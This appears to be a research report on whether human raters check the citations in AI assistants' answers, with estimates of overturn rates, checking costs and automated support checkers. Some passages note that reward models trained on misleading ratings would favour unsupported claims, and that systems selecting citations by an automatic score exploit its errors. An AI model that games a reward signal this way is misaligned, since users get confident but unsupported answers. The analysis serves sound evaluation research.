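McDonnell and colleagues also tested a version in which reviewers saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt, confirmed or changed the verdict, and explained why. One worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt but pasted in text about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer concluded that the worker had chosen the wrong option by accident. Without the excerpt, the reviewer would have had to judge the page from scratch.

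In this version, review corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones, raising accuracy from 78% to 96%. But McDonnell and colleagues also give 96% as the accuracy of four reviewers' combined verdicts. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so a team that pays for one reviewer should probably expect review to remove about a third of the errors overall.

Raters' independent verdicts can be compared only if enough raters judge the same items. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car features from adverts, planned to flag raters only if they agreed poorly with both other raters and a language model. Too few raters had judged the same records, so the rule flagged nobody. The researchers instead removed two of the 44 rater identities for poor agreement with the model alone. The removed raters' mistakes included linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and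 a steering wheel. A manual review concluded that both had misread the task, so low agreement can indicate confusion as well as skipped work.

### Why raters skip checks

Paying raters per answer is the most direct incentive to skip source checks. If an answer takes four minutes without checks and ten with them, a rater who never checks earns two and a half times as much per hour. Liu and colleagues paid a fixed amount for any answer with citations, so raters earned no more for checking eight links than for checking one. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that their task needs close reading, which is hard to get on crowdsourcing platforms that reward speed and low cost. Paying by the hour, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT, removes this incentive unless the employer also sets a quota.

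Time limits can make full compliance impossible. A five-minute limit on an answer with six citations leaves at most 50 seconds per page, including the time to read the answer and fill in the form. Raters who run out of time have to guess or abandon the task, and their guesses on planted items will look like carelessness. WebGPT required raters to complete the full procedure on only 10% of tasks, which was at least feasible.

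When a topic is unfamiliar, a rater can do every check and still approve bad citations. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI agents, an author without clinical expertise judged 50 citations from titles and abstracts. The author marked six as the wrong paper, and both of the language models used as judges had flagged five of those. One was an environmental chemistry paper cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. But one model also flagged 13 citations that the author had accepted, and the other flagged six. No expert settled who was right, and the sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these numbers don't give an error rate. They do suggest that non-specialists are better at spotting a paper from the wrong field than one from the right field that doesn't support the claim.

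Expertise and incentives don't guarantee accuracy either. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to verify claims in research reports on questions from their own fields. The experts chose the reports they felt most confident about and were told that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. They were right on only 60.8% of a small set of claims used to score them. Raters doing source checks may do better, because comparing a claim with one page is easier than verifying a claim in a long report. But an expert who got 39% of planted items wrong would have an 82% chance of missing at least three in ten, and the team might mistake those errors for skipped checks.

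Raters can complete the form without reading the source by pasting the claim and the page into a chatbot and copying back a verdict, an exact passage and a plausible reason. Records of clicks and time spent don't reveal this, and neither does checking the passage against the page if the chatbot quoted it correctly. Planted items can catch it, but only when the chatbot gets them wrong.

If raters delegated the checks to a model, the checks would probably be more lenient than an expert's. Hwang and colleagues compared a model's judgments with a researcher's on whether claims were fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model approved a claim that the researcher didn't, and these cases made up about a quarter of all the claims compared. Some of these claims were unclear, and agreement rose from 69% to 75% when the system that had produced many of them was excluded. The models in *OpenBioRQ*,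 however, were stricter than the non-expert. Delegated checks might therefore catch more bad citations than checks by a rater who doesn't know the subject, but fewer than checks by one who does.

Delegation also undermines the comparisons teams use to find poor raters. Two raters who consult the same model will tend to agree with each other, including when the model is wrong. If a team scores its raters against a language model, as *Auto-Features* did, a rater who copies that model's answers will get the best score.

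## How often does checking overturn an initial approval?

Studies of cited answers rarely include a second verdict from the same rater after a source check, so the overturn rate has to be estimated. For answers with five citations, recent audits suggest that raters who reject an answer over any unsupported citation would withdraw about a fifth of their approvals for one of the more accurate assistants and more than half for a less accurate one. If raters reject an answer only when its one central citation is unsupported, the figures fall to about 4% and 15%. All four figures assume that raters catch 70% of unsupported citations, and the first two also assume that citations fail independently.

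### What a direct test would involve

In a direct test, a rater would read an answer, record whether they approve of it, check each cited source, and then judge the whole answer again. A control group, chosen at random, would also judge the answers twice but would only reread them in between. The difference between the groups is the effect of the sources:

effect of checking = share of approvals withdrawn after the check − share withdrawn after rereading

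The control group matters because people can change their minds without new evidence. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, two raters who had read the same answer gave the same broad verdict on its usefulness (agree, neutral or disagree) 86.4% of the time. One person judging twice is probably more consistent than two people, but not perfectly consistent. If, for example, raters withdrew 30% of approvals after checking the sources and 8% after only rereading the answer, checking would account for 22 of the 30 percentage points.

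The researchers would also need to know which approvals should be withdrawn, since raters can withdraw one by mistake. The materials from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on judging AI answers with supporting information, would suit this purpose. They cover five facts about each of three threatened animals, such as the dangers the animal faces, with a correct and an incorrect answer for each fact.

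The test would need only about 320 approved answers per group to estimate an overturn rate near 30% to within five percentage points, or somewhat more answers if each rater judged many of them. Liu and colleagues collected ratings of more than 5,000 answers. If they had repeated their usefulness question after the source check, they would have had the second verdict, but not the control group.

Even this design could understate the effect of checking, because raters who have already given a verdict may be reluctant to change it. Adding a third group that gives its only verdict after checking would show how much this reluctance affects the results.

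### Experiments with part of this design

*Althea* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, comes closest to answering this question. It compared participants' judgments after the task with their own baseline judgments, and it included a control group. It also tested participants again ten days later, which matters less for a rating project because each rating is recorded when the rater submits it.

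An average change in accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts were overturned. If 15 of 100 verdicts change from wrong to right and another 15 change from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same despite 30 reversals. *Althea* also concerns claims to fact-check, not answers with citations. Where participants searched for evidence in their own way, the researchers relied on the participants' reports of how they had searched.

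In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with or without an AI fact-checking assistant. The assisted and unassisted ratings came from separate experiments. Raters with the assistant saw its findings above the sentence from the start, so they had no initial verdict to overturn.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a study closer to ordinary use. Participants asked nine AI assistants questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. The researchers recorded hovers and clicks on references but did not tell participants to look at them. As with Ding and colleagues' chatbot users, a link between looking at references and doubting answers would not show which came first.

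### Usefulness and support in the 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues' audit is still the most informative comparison of first impressions with source checks, because the same raters provided both. The raters scored usefulness on a five-point agreement scale before they saw the citations.

| Search engine | Usefulness out of 5 | Statements fully supported | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
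| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The average usefulness score was halfway between "agree" and "strongly agree", yet almost half the statements lacked full support and a quarter of the citations were inaccurate. If raters had had to reject any answer with an unsupported statement, they would have withdrawn many approvals.

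Nobody asked the raters to rate usefulness again, so the number of approvals they would have withdrawn by choice is unknown. A rater can find a bad citation and still consider the answer helpful. The 51.5% figure also counts statements with no citation, which a rater can notice without opening a source. Without YouChat, which often left statements uncited, the average across the other three engines is 65%.

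Raters' first impressions also changed little when the sources supported less of an answer. On factual questions with a short answer in Wikipedia, citations fully supported 63.4% of statements, and raters scored usefulness at 4.62. On essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, support fell to 44.3%, but usefulness fell only to 4.38. Checking would therefore probably overturn a larger share of approvals on open-ended questions.

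Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation accuracy, and conclude that the answers that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. But they calculated the correlation from the average scores of four search engines, whose usefulness scores span 0.28 of a point. With four data points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The pattern may well be real for these engines, but it doesn't establish that the more appealing answers from any one engine have worse citations. Liu and colleagues released their ratings, so other researchers could test this by comparing individual answers from the same engine.

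Their explanation is that engines that copy closely from sources cite accurately but give less useful answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the statements were largely irrelevant, and a source check doesn't penalise irrelevance.

### From unsupported statements to rejected answers

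Audits usually report the share of statements or citations that pass, but a rater approves or rejects a whole answer. Suppose that an answer makes n statements and that each has the same chance p of being supported, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one is unsupported is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − p^n

| Support rate per statement | 5 statements | 10 statements | 40 statements |
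|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 87% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 75% | 76% | 94% | Over 99% |

Even at a support rate of 95%, 40% of answers with ten statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. At 99%, about 10% would. A report with 40 statements would need a support rate of about 99.7% to have only a 10% chance of containing one.

The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes statements are unsupported independently of each other. With 100 answers of ten statements each, a support rate of 95% leaves 50 unsupported statements. The share of answers that fail could be anywhere from 5%, if those statements are all in the same five answers, to 50%, if each is in a different answer.

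Results for medical answers suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that breaks medical answers into statements and compares each one with the sources the answer provides. For GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one. If the answers were of similar length, about 60% of the statements in that half must have been unsupported. If every answer had made five statements and each had failed independently, 83% of the answers would have contained at least one unsupported statement.

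One likely reason is that a poor search affects everything the model writes from it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relevance of the retrieved pages largely determines how many statements have support. The kind of question matters too. SourceCheckup's questions came from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum. GPT-4's sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, well below its overall rate. When unsupported statements cluster in the same answers, checking reverses fewer approvals, but the answers affected tend to have several faults, which makes them easier to catch.

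SourceCheckup's figures are not overturn rates either, because GPT-4 made the judgments and no rater had approved the answers beforehand. GPT-4's verdicts matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. SourceCheckup was lenient in counting a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the answer had cited a different one for it.

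Raters' mistakes also add up across an answer. Two raters who each gave the wrong yes-or-no verdict on a random 10% of citations would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), as often as Liu and colleagues' raters did. At this error rate, a rater would wrongly fail at least one citation in 65% of perfectly sourced answers with ten citations. Real mistakes probably concentrate on borderline cases, so raters would wrongly fail answers with clear-cut citations less often. But a project that rejects answers over a single citation still has good reason to get a second opinion before it withdraws an approval.

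### Which failures count against an answer

A project can reduce the overturn rate by changing its approval rule. Suppose an answer has ten statements and each has a 95% chance of being supported. If any unsupported statement disqualifies an answer, 40% of answers fail. If only two central statements count, 10% fail. If one unsupported statement of any kind is allowed, about 9% fail.

In one of SourceCheckup's examples, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. Its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Because the dose is the main point of the answer, a rater who opened the source would have to withdraw approval under almost any rule.

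Other errors are easier to overlook. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows an answer that cites two cases as reaffirming the general rule against courts considering illegally obtained evidence, but both citations lead to the same decision, United States v. Havens. A strict rater might reject the answer for counting one case as two, but a rater who cares only about the central claim would probably approve it, since the general rule doesn't depend on the number of cases.

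Malaviya and colleagues asked 484 experts in 32 fields to evaluate AI answers to questions the experts had written themselves. The experts first rated an answer's usefulness, then judged whether the evidence supported each claim, whether the claim was correct and how relevant it was. Finally, they revised the answer, but they did not rate the original's usefulness again.

In the study, the evidence did not support about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law, and answers averaged 5.79 claims each. If failures were independent, about 92% of medical answers and 88% of legal ones would contain at least one unsupported claim. If failures were concentrated in as few answers as possible, the shares would be about 35% and 31%. Either way, a strict rule that rejects any answer with an unsupported claim would reverse many approvals.

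The relevance ratings suggest that a less strict rule would reverse noticeably fewer approvals. Between 30% and 40% of claims were not very relevant to the question, and some only restated it. The released data include relevance and support ratings for each claim, so a researcher could calculate the share of "useful" answers that would fail under each rule. The experts' revisions might also show where they found a serious problem, but they revised answers to improve citations as well as to correct facts, so an edit doesn't necessarily mean they withdrew their approval.

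Experts may also keep their approval because they know an unsupported claim is true. In many fields, experts judged more than 85% of the claims to be at least probably correct. A rater applying Rashkin and colleagues' "according to this source" test would have to ignore this knowledge, but an expert asked whether an answer is useful would not.

Answers written without searching were more often rated useful but were less well supported by their sources. Experts marked 87% to 89% of GPT-4's answers as useful when it didn't search, compared with 73% to 80% for systems that searched first. But more than 60% of the time, the pages GPT-4 cited from memory didn't match the claim at all. Checking sources could therefore change which of two answers a rater prefers, even if the rater found both useful at first.

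Poor sources also complicate the approval rule. For one question about breast cancer, the evidence was a blog comment. For about 51% of medical claims, experts did not rate the sources as fully reliable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Raters who apply all three tests will withdraw more approvals than raters who apply only the second, so an overturn rate is hard to interpret unless the project also publishes its approval rule.

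### How evidence changes people's judgments

The estimates so far concern flaws that a check could reveal, but raters also have to notice these flaws and act on them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how evidence affects people's judgments of whether a claim is true. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and split them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify.

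People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% for people who also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and to 74% for people who saw an explanation by ChatGPT based on those passages. The table divides the results by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of claims.

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
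|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Nobody judged the same claim before and after seeing evidence, so these figures only put limits on the number of reversals. If a single group had gone from 59% to 73% accuracy, at least 14% of its verdicts must have changed. As many as 68% could have changed, if the group had corrected all its original mistakes (41%) and all its final mistakes (27%) were new. Accuracy also counts accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one equally as errors, so it doesn't show how many of the changes would have been withdrawn approvals.

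The results for wrong explanations show the risk of relying on a model's account of the source to check an answer. Participants were 35% accurate and had only two possible verdicts, so they followed the wrong explanation 65% of the time. Many said that it looked convincing, particularly when it contained quotes, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Such an explanation would often reassure someone who had approved a false answer.

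Passages did less harm, but they hardly helped on these claims. People who saw passages were 54% accurate, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 16. Accuracy was lower, at 43%, for people who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation, but that difference could also be chance.

These claims were probably harder for everyone, and the passages sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. One participant looked for support for the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found mentions of only a couple of tours, and judged the claim true anyway. Missing evidence should make a source check easier, because the rater only has to record that the page doesn't support the claim. Raters may therefore catch more bad citations than the accuracy figures suggest, provided that they judge support rather than truth.

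Raters' confidence probably won't show which approvals need rechecking. When participants with evidence were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### An estimate for recent assistants

Citation accuracy varies so much between recent assistants that one overturn rate can't describe them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. Venkit and colleagues found between 40% and 80% across the systems they audited. The 48% that Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 is near the bottom of that range.

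The table converts these rates into estimates for an answer with five cited statements. The last column assumes that raters catch 70% of unsupported citations, a figure chosen for illustration, and never reject a supported one.

| System and audit | Citation accuracy | One decisive citation fails | At least one of five fails | Approval withdrawn under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with search, DeepResearch Bench | 94% | 6% | 27% | 19% |
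| Most accurate system, Venkit and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 67% | 53% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, DeepResearch Bench | 78% | 22% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, Onweller and colleagues | 48% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| Least accurate system, Venkit and colleagues | 40% | 60% | 99% | 93% |

The last two columns are probably too high because they are calculated as if failures were independent. If failures clustered completely, the figures for "at least one of five" would fall to those for one decisive citation. A plausible range for Claude with search is therefore 6% to 27%, before allowing for flaws that raters miss.

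Differences between the audits also explain part of the spread. For example, a citation may have to support more text under Onweller and colleagues' rule for uncited sentences than in an audit that assigns it to a single claim. The audits also include answers that raters would have rejected before checking the sources, whereas an overturn rate covers only answers they initially approved. Liu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect approved answers to have better citations, but nobody has compared approved and rejected answers in these newer systems.

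Uncited statements would raise the overturn rate if the approval rule counts them as failures. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, a news report on Venkit and colleagues' audit, reports that roughly a quarter to nearly half of claims in search modes were unsupported. Even at a quarter, 76% of answers with five statements would contain a failure if failures were independent. In the long reports of one deep research system, 97.5% of claims were unsupported. Under a strict rule, a rater would have to reject practically every such report, and the overturn rate would not show which reports were better.

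For long reports, a project needs a rule that focuses on important claims. Reports in Hwang and colleagues' study had five to eight central claims each. If claims are 94% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that at least one central claim in a report fails is between 27% and 39%, so the rule can still distinguish between reports to some extent.

Results from a second benchmark, DRACO, suggest more reversals than the 94% figure does. On its 100 tasks, drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Medicine and law had the rubrics with the most penalties. The citation and accuracy figures are rubric scores, not necessarily shares of supported citations, so they can't go into the formula.

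None of the estimates counts approvals that raters would withdraw because a source is unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds no current benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage, and the source's reliability.

More searching by the model may not reduce the number of overturned approvals. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models and found that factual accuracy fell as the models searched more, while scores for working links and relevant pages stayed stable. A team that monitored only links and relevance could therefore miss a rise in approvals that a source check would overturn.

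## What does checking cost, and can quotes or automated checks lower the cost?

In Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines, answers with citations took raters about four minutes each, and answers without them took about one and a half. Software that points raters to the exact passage or number behind a claim has cut checking time by 20% to 53% in experiments. Automated checkers need no rater time, and some of them rank systems much as raters do. But they are less reliable on individual citations, so they are more useful for choosing what people should check than for replacing the check.

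### Measured times

Published times cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank protocols by speed.

| Study and task | Average time per rater | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, chatbot answers | 375 seconds in the pilot, 137 at the start of the main work, 73 at the end | Judging clarity and support with the source on screen, plus written reasons in the pilot |
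| Rashkin and colleagues, news summaries | 687, 308 and 264 seconds at the same stages | The same, with a whole news article as the source |
| Rashkin and colleagues, descriptions of tables | 325, 238 and 194 seconds at the same stages | The same, with a table as the source |
| Liu and colleagues, search engine answers | About 4 minutes | Rating the answer, then opening and judging every cited page |
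| Nakano and colleagues, pairs of answers | About 10 minutes | Comparing two answers with quoted passages, with a full claim-by-claim check compulsory on 10% of tasks for most of the project |

Rashkin and colleagues' times exclude opening links and waiting for pages to load. They are also per rater, and five raters judged each item. Even at the final speed, a chatbot answer took about 6 minutes of rater time in total, and a summary took 22. Most answers in Liu and colleagues' study, each judged by one rater, took less time than that.

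Typing out reasons seems to take raters a lot of time. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the drop from 375 to 137 seconds mainly to raters no longer doing so, although the raters were also still learning the task during the pilot. Copying a passage may take much less time, since it added only two seconds per task for experienced workers in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment.

WebGPT's ten-minute figure averages full checks with shorter comparisons. If a full check took 25 minutes, for example, the other comparisons would have averaged a little over eight. At ten minutes each, the project's 21,500 comparisons took nearly 3,600 hours. Nakano and colleagues did not think they could easily split the task into much simpler ones, but considered doing so a promising direction for research.

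Some of the raters' work may also be unusable. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) point out that GopherCite's evaluation on Natural Questions kept only 115 of the 307 questions shown to raters, because they skipped some. Their main criticism is that this makes the results hard to interpret, but it also raises the cost of each usable result.

### The added cost per answer

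Liu and colleagues paid raters $1.00 per answer with citations and $0.38 per answer without, based on a rate of $15 an hour. At that rate, the payments cover 4 minutes and about 1.5 minutes, so citations added roughly 2.5 minutes, or 62 cents, per answer. The 1.5 minutes is inferred from the pay, not measured, and the raters saw different answers with and without citations. Even so, this estimates the added cost more directly than a comparison between separate studies.

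The whole audit was fairly cheap. Paying raters the full dollar for every answer, including the repeat ratings used to measure agreement, would have cost about $6,000, before Amazon's fees and training.

The cost of each withdrawn approval depends on how many answers have bad citations. For answers with five citations from one of the more accurate recent assistants, the earlier estimate was that raters would withdraw about 19% of approvals under a strict rule. Checking costs 62 cents per answer, so each withdrawal would cost about $3.25. If only one central citation counts, raters would withdraw about 4% of approvals. Each withdrawal would then cost about $15 if raters checked all five citations, or about $3 if they checked only the central one. A team with little money is therefore better off checking only the claims that matter most, since each withdrawal costs about the same and corrects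 a more serious error.

A fixed price per task can also include extra pay for slow work, which keeps pricing simple while giving raters less incentive to rush. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), a study of more precise citations, set prices per task to give about $12 an hour and paid extra if tasks took more than 5% longer than expected.

### What 1,000 hours buys

With 1,000 hours of rater time, a team can collect 40,000 quick ratings at 1.5 minutes each or 15,000 checked ratings at 4 minutes each. The quick ratings contain more mistakes, so the team needs a way to compare quantity with accuracy. A common approximation is:

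information = N × (1 − 2e)²

Here N is the number of ratings and e is the share that are wrong at random. If a correct preference counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average rating is 1 − 2e. If half the ratings are wrong, the average is zero and the ratings contain no information. If errors halve the average, the team needs four times as many ratings to distinguish it from chance, which is why the formula squares 1 − 2e. The approximation works best when even careful raters often disagree about which answer is better.

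The error rates in this comparison are assumptions.

| | Quick ratings | Checked ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in 1,000 hours | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Share wrong at random | 30% | 15% |
| Value of each rating, (1 − 2e)² | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Equivalent number of error-free ratings | 6,400 | 7,350 |

Checking comes out about 15% ahead, but a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. Quick ratings are the better choice if fewer than about 29% of them are wrong. If 25% were wrong, they would be worth as much as 10,000 error-free ratings.

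The assumed 15% error rate is at least plausible. Two raters who each made random mistakes at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time, compared with 58% if their error rate were 30%. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time. But agreement rates don't detect mistakes that raters share.

### Errors that more ratings can't remove

The budget calculation underestimates the value of checking because it treats every mistake as random. Collecting more ratings partly cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that raters share.

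Suppose one comparison in five includes an attractive answer with an unsupported claim, like the Webb telescope's "first direct image of an exoplanet". Quick raters choose the wrong answer in 70% of these comparisons and 20% of the others. Their overall error rate is still 30%, as in the table. On the ordinary comparisons, more ratings help. On the misleading ones, they make the result worse:

| Quick raters judging a misleading pair | Chance that the majority chooses correctly |
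|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 101 | Practically zero |

The more such ratings a reward model is trained on, the more consistently it would favor unsupported claims. The formula doesn't show this problem because squaring removes the minus sign. An error rate of 70% gives (1 − 1.4)², or 0.16, the same as an error rate of 30%. The formula measures how much the model learns from the ratings, whether or not what it learns is correct.

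Checked ratings could be wrong 15% of the time overall, with error rates of 30% on misleading comparisons and about 11% on the others. Most raters would then choose correctly in both groups, so collecting more ratings would help in both. Real source checks may not achieve this unless they reduce the mistakes raters share as well as the random ones. If careful raters are still misled by the same claims, the bias will remain despite the money spent on checking.

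This is also why a team needs separate error rates for answers with attractive unsupported claims, and can't settle the matter by comparing overall error rates.

### Quotes, highlights and links to data

Showing raters exact quotations can reduce the work of checking, because they don't have to search for the relevant passage. WebGPT and GopherCite did this, but neither project measured how much time it saved compared with reading the full pages.

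*Attribute First, then Generate* tests a system that first selects short spans of text from its sources and sorts them into one group for each planned sentence. It then writes each sentence from its group, so those spans serve as the citation. The researchers compared this with a standard method in which the same model, Google's Gemini, cites whole documents. Raters judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

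| Task and citation | Checking time | Sentences judged fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, whole documents | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summary, highlighted spans | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Long answer, whole documents | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
| Long answer, highlighted spans | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

Highlights cut checking time by 53% on summaries and 41% on long answers. Both savings were about 25 seconds, although the highlighted spans were about 11 times shorter than the documents for summaries and 45 times shorter for long answers. Raters without highlights presumably skimmed the documents, and raters with highlights still had to read the sentence and make a decision. The systems also wrote different texts, which may explain part of the difference in time.

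The lower support score for summaries shows a disadvantage of short citations. Raters marked 109 sentences as unsupported by their highlights, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. Raters who see only the highlights may therefore reject claims that the page supports. They can also approve claims that the rest of the page contradicts, as with GopherCite's isolated quotes. Letting raters expand the surrounding text would reduce both problems but would save them less time.

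Data in tables allow even more precise links. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote summaries of basketball games with placeholders for values from a table of statistics. Software replaced each placeholder with its value, so a reader could hover over a number and see which cell it came from.

Sixty people recruited through Prolific each judged four summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each incorrect summary contained one number taken from the wrong cell, within two units of the correct value. Decisions took an average of 1.98 minutes with links, about 20% less time than the 2.50 minutes without them. Participants found the errors equally often with and without links.

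A summary can be wrong even when its link leads to the exact number it gives. If the summary credits one player's points to another, the rater sees a matching number and has to notice that it belongs to someone else. Participants were 5% more confident with the links but no more accurate, so a team shouldn't treat raters' enthusiasm for a tool as evidence that it improves their judgments.

Highlights could let a team collect considerably more checked ratings in the same time. If they cut the 2.5 minutes of checking by 41%, as they did for long answers, a rating would take about 3 minutes, and a team could collect 20,000 in 1,000 hours. Those would be equivalent to 9,800 error-free ratings if the error rate stayed at 15%. With a 20% cut in checking time, the equivalent would be about 8,400. With the 41% cut, highlights would still be worth using if they raised the error rate, as long as it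 stayed below about 20%.

### Checking fewer citations or fewer answers

A team can also save time by checking fewer citations. In the TREC 2024 evaluation, Thakur and colleagues allowed systems to cite up to 20 passages per sentence but had raters judge only the first. For an answer with 12 sentences and three citations in each, this cuts the work from 36 comparisons to 12. Even so, raters completed only 36 topics. A system can also put its best citation first, leaving weaker ones unchecked, and the first citation may only partly support a sentence that needs two sources.

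Using fewer raters per item also lowers the cost. *RARR* (2022), a system that searches for evidence and revises a model's text to match it, used three raters per example in the pilot and one afterwards. Using one rater instead of three cuts the cost of the main work by two-thirds. The pilot shows whether the instructions produce consistent verdicts, but with only one rater per item, later mistakes are harder to notice.

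Checking a random sample of answers measures the overturn rate without taking much rater time. If raters check 10% of answers, the average time is about 1.75 minutes per answer, so they can complete about 34,000 ratings in 1,000 hours, including 3,400 with a source check. That is enough to estimate an overturn rate near 20% to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the other 90% of mistaken approvals remain in the data, and the developer can't identify them from the sample.

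Checking the riskiest answers should find more errors for the same effort, though simple rules for choosing them may not help much. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 32% of citations were inaccurate in answers to the All Souls essay questions, compared with 23% for factual questions with short answers. Checking essay answers instead of short factual ones would find about nine more inaccurate citations per 100 checked. A tool that assesses each citation could do better, as long as its mistakes are not too similar to the raters'.

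### Entailment models

AutoAIS automates Rashkin and colleagues' "according to this source" test. It uses an entailment model, which classifies whether one text establishes what another claims. The model returns 1 if the source supports an answer and 0 if not, and a system's score is the share of its answers that receive a 1.

Bohnet and colleagues found that AutoAIS scores for whole systems correlated with human scores at 0.96, but that the correlation was much lower for individual answers. Both results can hold because mistakes partly cancel out in an average. If a classifier gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, systems that support 60%, 70% and 80% of their answers would score about 56%, 62% and 68%, which still ranks them correctly. A developer could use such a tool to choose between systems, but a verification requirement involves judging each answer.

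Bohnet and colleagues also found that when a system used AutoAIS to choose its citations, raters scored it lower than expected from its AutoAIS score. As with choosing the best of 64 answers, picking the highest-scoring passage favours passages that the scorer overrates.

*RARR* reports that automated and human attribution scores had a correlation of 0.74, and that the automated classifier tended to approve unsupported sentences. Using it to decide which answers pass would therefore let through some of the errors that a source check is meant to catch.

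AutoAIS can also exaggerate differences in how well systems' answers are supported by their sources. For long answers in *Attribute First, then Generate*, the method that cited whole documents scored 49.8% on AutoAIS and the method with highlights scored 89.3%, a gap of nearly 40 points. Raters gave them 87.6% and 94.4%, a gap of about 7. One possible reason is that the classifier is less accurate on long sources. Another is that about 27% of sentences from the whole-document method had no citation, which may have affected the AutoAIS and rater scores differently.

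### Raters who edit a model's verdict

A language model can give raters a verdict to confirm or change. Thakur and colleagues compared raters who edited GPT-4o's labels with raters who worked from scratch. A separate person then judged 537 of the cases where the rater and GPT-4o disagreed.

| | Rating from scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Pairs of sentences and passages | 6,742 | 4,165 |
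| Rater chose the same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Rater chose "no support" and GPT-4o "full support" | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| In disagreements, third person agreed with the rater | 31% | 37% |
| In disagreements, third person agreed with GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from about 0.33 to 0.57 in the editing condition when calculated from the published totals. The higher agreement therefore does not come from a different mix of labels, but the difference in topics may explain some of the rise.

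Raters found no support where GPT-4o chose "full support" about as often as before. Agreement increased mainly in less clear cases, especially those involving partial support. GPT-4o's label may have helped raters apply a vague category consistently, or raters may have accepted the label when unsure.

In the remaining disagreements, the third person sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the raters 37%. If the raters had carefully corrected GPT-4o's mistakes, the third person should usually have sided with them. A rough calculation that counts the third person's verdicts as correct, along with every label on which the rater and GPT-4o agreed, puts raters' accuracy at 70% from scratch and 82% when editing. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's own labels on the topics used for editing were 87% accurate, so the raters' changes made them worse overall.

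This calculation probably makes both look too accurate, because nobody rechecked the labels they agreed on. If GPT-4o led a rater to accept a wrong label, that label is counted as correct. The third person may also have been unusually lenient, because they chose "full support" in half of the disputed cases. The results suggest that assistance can improve labels when the model is more accurate than the rater, but they don't show that the rater is checking the model effectively.

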